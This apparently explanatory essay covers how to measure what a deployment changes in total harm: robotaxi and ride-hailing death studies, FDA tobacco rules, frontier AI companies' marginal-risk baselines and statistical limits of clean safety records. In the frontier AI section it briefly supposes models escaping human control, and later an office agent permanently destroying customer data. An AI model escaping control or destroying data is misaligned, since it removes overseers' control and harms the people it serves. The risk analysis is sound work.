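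Every added requirement could delay deployment, and delay usually led to more deaths in Kalra and Groves's model. They compared deploying cars that were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting for cars that were 75% or 90% safer. The public may want more than a 10% improvement. Koopman and Widen cite a survey-based study suggesting that people would tolerate cars four or five times as safe as human drivers and broadly accept cars a hundred times as safe.

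The number of lives lost by delaying automated cars depends on how much human driving they would replace. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If automated cars would have replaced 1% of the driving with 10% fewer deaths per mile, a year's delay means about 40 more deaths. If they would have replaced 20% with 80% fewer deaths per mile, it means 6,400 more. Both figures would be lower if the cars also led to more driving, and higher if the delay slowed the cars' improvement.

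Kalra and Groves's argument works best against a demand for near-perfect cars, which most of Koopman and Widen's criteria don't make. Engineers can test whether a car stops at red lights without waiting years for crash statistics. Koopman and Widen recommend following safety standards partly because nobody can confirm a fall in deaths until a fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles. Kalra and Groves's argument is stronger against a strict ban on any risk transfer, which could block a car that slightly endangers one group even if it prevents many deaths.

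### A law that counts new users

American tobacco law addresses a distinction like the one between replaced and new tasks. An e-cigarette is probably much less harmful than a cigarette, so it helps a smoker who switches completely, but it harms a teenager who would otherwise never have used nicotine.

Under the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a new tobacco product only if selling it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency must consider the population as a whole, including whether existing users become more or less likely to stop using tobacco and whether non-users become more or less likely to start.

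Suppose vaping does a fifth of the harm of smoking. Each smoker who switches avoids four-fifths of a smoker's harm, and each new user who would otherwise have used nothing adds a fifth. The product reduces harm overall only if it attracts fewer than four such new users for every smoker who switches. A smoker who would have quit but takes up vaping instead also adds harm, which is why the legal test covers stopping as well as starting.

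In 2021, the FDA used this test to refuse applications from two related companies, Triton Distribution and Vapetasia, for e-cigarette liquids with flavours such as fruit and desserts. These flavours appeal strongly to teenagers, and the companies hadn't shown that the liquids' added benefit to adult smokers, compared with tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes, outweighed that risk. The choice of baseline was decisive because the liquids could compare well with cigarettes, but smokers who wanted to switch could already use tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes, which attracted fewer teenagers.

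The companies argued that the FDA had unfairly changed the evidence it required. In April 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument, though it sent a narrower question about the companies' marketing plans back to a lower court. A product can pass the same test. In January 2025, the FDA authorised 20 Zyn nicotine pouch products, citing evidence that many adult smokers and users of other smokeless tobacco had switched to them completely and that few teenagers used them.

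A similar test for robotaxis would weigh passengers who stop driving against those who switch from the bus or make extra trips. For a health chatbot, it would weigh people who would otherwise get no advice against those who would have seen a doctor. The tobacco test gives little weight to new users' enjoyment, but a new robotaxi trip may take someone to hospital, so regulators would have to change the test to count such benefits alongside the harm.

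The forecast is also difficult because nobody knows before launch exactly who will use a product. The tobacco law partly deals with this by letting the FDA require reports after authorisation and withdraw a product if the balance turns out worse than expected.

### Marginal risk and frontier AI

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have had to write many of their own rules. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that existing risk-management standards for AI mainly cover systems with narrow purposes. Frontier companies often assess *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline. Chen and colleagues similarly compare an AI with the office process it would replace, but frontier companies mostly apply the idea to rare disasters, such as a biological weapon attack.

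How much risk a new model appears to add depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology available in 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already released. Suppose the yearly chance of a successful attack is 1% without modern AI, 1.5% with the models already available and 1.55% once a new one comes out. The new model appears to add 0.55 percentage points against the pre-AI baseline but only 0.05 against the post-AI baseline.

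Some companies use both:

| Company | Baseline in its safety policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021, for biological and chemical weapons; rivals' models, when deciding whether to relax safeguards |
| Anthropic | The best AI models of 2023, as an example, for novel weapons; rivals' models, when deciding whether to proceed despite high industry-wide risk |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with weaker security, when setting its own security |
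| Meta | Whether a disaster would happen without this particular model |
| Microsoft | Tools and information available now, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools such as web search, which may include other models |

The last four rows come from *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) and describe the policies in force in October 2025. OpenAI's entry comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, according to its *Path to Astra*.

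OpenAI and Anthropic therefore use a fixed, older baseline to judge whether some abilities are dangerous, and a moving one to judge how much their own precautions matter. Both set conditions on using the moving baseline. OpenAI would relax its safeguards only if doing so didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to explain how it compared itself with competitors. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and an independent trust must approve the risk report.

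A moving baseline can let risk grow without any single step looking large. Suppose a company accepts any model that raises risk by no more than 5% over the previous model. If each release adds the full 5%, risk is 63% higher after ten releases and 165% higher after 20. If the company instead measured each release against the original risk and set a limit of 20%, the fourth would fail. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that comparing new models with existing ones could make total risk grow exponentially in this way.

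There is still a good case for using marginal risk, because it measures what a decision changes, just as *c* does for a new task. Without a baseline, a company would have to count everything its model can explain about dangerous chemicals as added risk, even information found in any library. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a downloadable model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. Marginal risk is also usually easier to estimate than total risk. A safeguard that every attacker can avoid by using a rival's model may inconvenience honest users without preventing much harm.

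Anthropic also makes an argument about competition. In its first policy, the company aimed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable and promised to pause if it couldn't, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Anthropic now says that pausing while others continue could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but the argument also suits a company that wants to keep selling its models. Every developer can make the same argument, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that each could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

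The argument from rivals' models is most plausible for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose the least protected model. But Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers always know which model is least protected, and some could combine two models to do more than either allows. The argument is much less plausible for accidents. Suppose a rival's chatbot gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in 100,000. If a company with 50 million users lowers its safeguards to the same level, it harms about 500 more people, and the rival's record doesn't reduce that number. Similarly, if two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

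The company would also have to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work. Developers struggle to measure both even for their own models. Williams and colleagues note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

Even a pre-AI baseline can miss new activity if companies test only how much a model helps each person. Suppose ten people a year attempt some attack and each has a 1% chance of success, which averages 0.1 successful attacks a year. If AI doubles each person's chance of success, such a test will show twice the risk. But if easier access also triples the number of attempts, the average rises to 0.6, six times the original. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates each part of a scenario from historical frequencies and incident reports before adding the effect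 of AI, so it could include a change in the number of attempts.

Relative increases can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. It recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms, and using marginal risk only for existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, not for new ones AI creates.

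A ceiling on total risk, like the one in MEM, would stop small increases from adding up indefinitely, but it would be hard to apply because catastrophes are too rare to provide good statistics and no single company controls the total. A company could still publish its comparison with both baselines and say when it considers the total too high. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. It argues that outside bodies would ideally decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let companies compare themselves with downloadable models when deciding how well to protect a model from theft, but doesn't yet make clear whether they can do so for other safety measures.

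## Measuring what a deployment changes

To apply something like the tobacco test to robotaxis or chatbots, a regulator would need to know what people do differently because the system exists. Tests of the system's performance can't measure this, even when randomised like the MASAI trial. To estimate the effect of making a system available, researchers have to compare people or places that have it with others that don't. They also have to count all the relevant harm in both groups, including harm that didn't directly involve the system.

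### Giving access at random

The strongest design offers the system to a random half of a group. Suppose a health insurer randomly chooses 50,000 of 100,000 members, offers them a medical chatbot, and counts late diagnoses in both halves a year later. The difference between the halves is the average effect of offering the chatbot. The count has to include members who ignored the offer, because those who accept may be sicker or more careful than the rest. If a fifth of the members offered the chatbot use it, and it affects nobody else, its average effect on users is five times the average effect of the offer.

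The result also depends on which tools the half without AI can use. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, give advice on experiments that test whether AI makes people better at causing harm. They recommend letting the group without AI keep its search engines and other usual tools, since removing them would exaggerate what the AI adds. They also recommend recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

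Randomly assigning access measures a deployment's effect only if one person's access doesn't affect anyone else. Robotaxis don't meet this condition, because they add traffic. Suppose a city's residents have 10 road injuries a year per 10,000 people, and the city gives a random half of them free robotaxi rides. The rides prevent 2 injuries per 10,000 people in that half, but the extra traffic adds 1 per 10,000 in each half. The half with free rides then has 9 injuries per 10,000, and the other half has 11. Comparing the two would suggest that the rides prevent injuries, but the city as a whole still has 10 per 10,000.

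Researchers could avoid this by randomising whole towns, so that the result includes the extra traffic. But they would need many towns, and a company would have to let chance decide where it operates. The chauffeur experiments had neither kind of control group. They compared each household's travel when it had a chauffeur with its travel in ordinary weeks.

### Launching in one place after another

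Companies seldom launch a system everywhere on the same day, so researchers can compare places that have it with places still waiting for it. They usually do this with difference-in-differences, as in the Cursor study, to estimate the average effect of the system's arrival on the places that got it, over the period studied. Because researchers can count every crash in a city, the estimate includes effects on people who never use the service.

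As with Cursor, the two groups need to share the same underlying trend, and they won't if a company starts in cities where traffic was about to grow anyway. Effects can also spill over into the comparison group. If drivers from a city with the service cause crashes while working in a suburb that officially doesn't have it yet, the estimated effect will be too small.

A subtler problem arises when researchers compare later cities with earlier ones. Suppose a service causes one extra death in a city's first year and two in each year after that, and City A gets it a year before City B. In the year City B gets the service, deaths rise by one in both cities, so comparing the two increases gives an effect of zero. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only with places that don't have the service yet. A company that has to expand gradually anyway could also launch in a random order, which would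 deal with the problem of booming cities with little extra effort.

Removing a system can be as informative as launching it. *Do E-Scooter Speed Governance Policies Reduce Harsh Acceleration and Deceleration?* (2026) studies a scooter company that withdrew its ungoverned speed mode from 52 cities after national regulators issued guidance. The mode's share of trips fell from 54.6% to 1.4% within a month. The study compares cities where riders had used the mode a lot with cities where they had used it little. Because every city lost the mode at the same time, the study avoids the problem of comparing cities that changed early with cities that changed late.

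### Similar places with and without the system

Sometimes only one place differs from the rest. British Columbia kept ride-hailing out of Vancouver until January 2020, mainly to protect the taxi industry, while most large North American cities had Uber by about 2014. *VancUber* (Cairncross, Hall and Palsson, 2024) uses this difference to estimate how ride-hailing would have affected the city. The method assumes that Vancouver with Uber would have developed as the comparison cities did.

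The answer depends on which city they choose. Ride-hailing appears to raise public transport use by 4.1% if they compare Vancouver with Seattle and by 1.8% with Toronto, but to lower it by 3.8% with Portland. To avoid relying on a single city, they built a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of cities that matched Vancouver's record before 2013. For road deaths, the best match was 84% St Paul and 16% Boston. The resulting confidence interval ran from 31% fewer deaths to 199% more, which is too wide to be useful.

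One year's estimate was a statistically significant 92% increase in road deaths. Cairncross and colleagues didn't believe it, because ride-hailing made up only 5.6% of driving in the central counties of six large American cities. Ride-hailing would have had to be more than fifteen times as dangerous per mile as other driving to cause that increase.

Robotaxi fleets are probably still too small for this method to detect their effect on deaths. Suppose a city has 40 road deaths a year, and robotaxis take over 3% of its driving and are 80% safer. They would prevent about one death a year, while chance alone moves the total by about six in either direction. Streetsblog NYC (2026) points out that total driving has risen in San Francisco and that Waymo may be partly responsible. That may be true, but we can't tell how much of the rise Waymo caused without comparing San Francisco to other cities.

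### Asking users

The weakest and cheapest design is to ask users what they would otherwise have done. Their answers give the share of tasks that are new and what those tasks displaced, but researchers still have to calculate the change in harm from the risk of each alternative. In a survey of over 4,000 people in seven American metropolitan areas, only 39% said they would have driven, shared a car or taken a taxi if ride-hailing hadn't existed.

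Asking users what they would have done without a service assumes that they know. Someone who sold their car two years ago because Uber was convenient may truthfully answer that they would have taken the bus today. But if Uber had never existed, they would still own the car. Surveys of users also miss effects on other people, such as pedestrians who now have to watch for cars stopping in odd places. These surveys are most useful alongside a comparison of places with and without the service, which can show how much total harm changed but often not why.

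### Uber, Lyft and road deaths

According to Cairncross and colleagues, Uber found that its vehicles had half as many fatal crashes per mile as the American average, partly because its trips are more urban and slower. Like Waymo's crash rate, this figure doesn't show whether the service reduced total harm, because some passengers would otherwise have driven home drunk and others would have taken a train.

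In *The Cost of Convenience* (2020), Barrios, Hochberg and Yi tried to measure the total effect of ride-hailing on fatal crashes. They counted all fatal crashes, whether or not a ride-hailing car was involved, in 2,970 American cities and towns with at least 10,000 people, for each quarter from 2001 to 2016. By the end, 1,199 of these places had Uber or Lyft. They compared changes in crashes in places that had just got ride-hailing with changes elsewhere, allowing for population, income and each place's existing trend.

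Road deaths rose by about 3% after ride-hailing arrived, and deaths in crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists rose by a similar amount. The increase was concentrated in the largest cities and in places where more people had used public transport. Total driving and new car registrations also rose. The increase in deaths was smallest on weekend nights, when ride-hailing is most likely to replace drunk drivers. It also appeared only in crashes involving the fairly new four-door cars that ride-hailing companies accept, which makes an unrelated cause, such as a change in the weather or the economy, less likely.

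Greenwood and Wattal, studying California, and Peck, studying New York City, found instead that deaths fell after Uber arrived. Both studies focused mainly on drunk driving. *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and Davis, 2021) used better data than either, because Uber provided monthly trip counts for almost every neighbourhood in the country.

| | Barrios and colleagues | Anderson and Davis |
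|---|---|---|
| Places in the main analysis | 2,970 cities and towns | 36,780 neighbourhoods |
| Measure of ride-hailing | Date of launch | Number of Uber trips nearby |
| Effect on all road deaths | About +3% | −4.0% |
| Effect on alcohol-related deaths | Little change, perhaps a small rise | −6.1% |

Anderson and Davis estimate a total of 494 lives saved in 2019. That is about 1.4% of the road deaths in an average year of their data, so the 4.0% must refer to the neighbourhoods they studied, although their summary applies it to the whole country. A later version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), gives 5.4%, explicitly for areas where ride-hailing operates.

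Anderson and Davis attribute the conflicting results mostly to the use of launch dates, which explain under 3% of the variation in how much people used Uber. This measure counts a city as having Uber from the first day, even if hardly anyone rides. When Anderson and Davis used launch dates themselves, they got eight estimates, some positive and some negative, and none statistically significant. But launch dates can't be the whole explanation, because Barrios and colleagues also measured use by how often people searched Google for Uber and Lyft, and still found that deaths rose with use.

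Results for drunk driving also depend on how researchers handle earlier trends. Suppose alcohol-related deaths were already falling in a city before Uber came. If researchers ignore this trend, they may credit Uber with the later fall. If they assume the fall would have continued in a straight line, they will blame Uber when it slows for other reasons. Barrios and colleagues found fewer alcohol-related deaths when they left out each city's trend and slightly more when they included it. They found an increase in all road deaths either way, though it was about half as large without the trends.

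The effects of ride-hailing may also vary by place. *Ride-Hailing and Road Traffic Crashes* (Morrison, Kirk and colleagues, 2022) lists several that can offset each other. More cars on the road cause more crashes, but they also slow the traffic. Ride-hailing cars tend to be newer than average, but their drivers may be tired or distracted. Where public transport is good, fewer people drive home drunk, so ride-hailing has fewer drunk-driving trips to replace.

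Anderson and Davis's result probably deserves more weight, because they measured how much people actually used Uber. To check that nothing else was changing in the same neighbourhoods, they also looked at deaths between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. and found almost no effect. This is also some evidence against a large effect from extra traffic, since ride-hailing cars are on the road during the day too. But Uber decided which data to release, and outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis. After more than a decade of ride-hailing, economists still disagree about whether it has increased or reduced road deaths. Across 12 studies that Cairncross and colleagues reviewed, estimates ranged from 25.3% fewer deaths to 3.3% more, with a median of almost zero.

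A deployment may also affect deaths that don't happen on the road. *Ridesharing and External-Cause Mortality* reports that deaths from accidents, violence and other external causes rose by roughly 10% among people aged 18 to 45 after UberX arrived, mostly because of alcohol and drugs. One possible reason is that people drink more when they don't have to drive home. The size of the increase is doubtful because the study relies on launch dates, but an increase of this kind would not show up in crash counts.

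### Releasing a system without a comparison

When a company updates a chatbot for all its users on the same day, no users remain on the old version for comparison. The company can still set a limit on total harm in advance. Suppose it decides that an office agent may permanently destroy customer data at most five times a year, and estimates from tests that this happens once in 100,000 jobs. The agent can then do 500,000 jobs a year. If customers give it two million, it will cause about 20 such losses a year, four times the limit, even though its failure rate hasn't changed. The company would have to make the agent safer or restrict its use.

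Releasing the system in stages makes such a limit easier to keep. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes how Waymo started in a small part of Austin and expanded as data confirmed that its cars met numerical thresholds for performance. These thresholds are useful, but a company should also have to stop if the system changes how much people do or what they do instead. Each stage has to last long enough for slow harms to appear, since a missed cancer, for example, may take two years to come to light.

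The company should write its stopping rules before it sees any results. If it checks for a significant difference ten times during a release, at the usual 5% level each time, it has about a 19% chance of finding one even if the system changes nothing. A medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works so well has a randomly assigned control group and a stopping rule fixed in advance. Waymo's record has neither, though eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* quotes a neurosurgeon, Jonathan Slotkin, who likens it to such a trial.

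Companies also need to record exposure from the first day, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. Waymo publishes more about its mileage than its rivals do, yet *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) had to estimate its miles over an 11-month period from occasional announcements. The plausible total ranged from 100 to 130 million miles, so the crash rate is uncertain by 30% even before accounting for chance. Before launch, a company should also ask people how they manage without the system, while they can still answer from experience.

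### What a clean early record proves

If a system completes *n* tasks without an accident, its true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If each task has a probability *p* of an accident, the chance of no accidents in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one accident.

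| Tasks without an accident | Highest plausible rate | Accidents per year at that rate, with a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

A pilot with 1,000 perfect results therefore can't rule out thousands of accidents a year after a full launch.

The same arithmetic explains why deaths are so hard to study. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by the research organisation RAND that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no worse than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. The distance also depends on the human baseline used. If it is the insurance institute's figure for Waymo's cities, one fatal crash per 45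 million miles, 135 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), the RAND report behind that calculation, concluded that companies couldn't drive this far before letting the public use their cars. Waymo has now covered about 271 million driverless miles, but largely by running a commercial service. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* quotes Koopman as saying that it will take a billion miles to know how deaths turn out.

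A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety if nobody looked hard for accidents. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers searched for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a company notices only half of its system's accidents, the upper limit on the accident rate doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

The rule also applies separately to each kind of task. If a pilot of 10,000 tasks included only 300 new ones and had no accidents, the upper bound on the accident rate would be 0.03% overall but 1% for the new tasks. The rule is valid only if tasks are independent, so it doesn't cover common-cause failures.

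Some harms happen without the system too, so they will also occur among users of a safe system. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the researchers could have concluded that the risk was at most 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 of the patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a similar group who didn't take it. A company testing a health chatbot has the same problem, because some of its users will fall seriously ill whatever the chatbot tells them.

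### What a safety claim should report

A company that claims its system reduces harm should report at least six things. The example below is for an imaginary robotaxi service that wants to expand within a city.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 10 million miles last year, 4.5 million of them empty; 30 million expected next year |
| Share that are new | 55% of passenger trips didn't replace a car trip |
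| Likely alternatives to the new tasks | Bus or train for 30% of all trips, walking or cycling for 15%, no trip for 10% |
| Who bears the harm | 5 injuries to robotaxi passengers, 4 to people in other cars, 3 to pedestrians and cyclists |
| Effects on others | Total injuries fell by 2% in districts with the service, relative to districts still waiting for it (95% confidence interval: 6% fewer to 2% more) |
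| Result that would reverse the decision | Expansion stops if the data can't rule out a 3% rise in total injuries, or if one fault strands more than 20 cars |

The company has to choose the limits in the last row before it sees the results in the row above. Here the data are still consistent with a 2% rise in injuries, so the service passes with a limit of 3% but would have failed with a limit of 1%.
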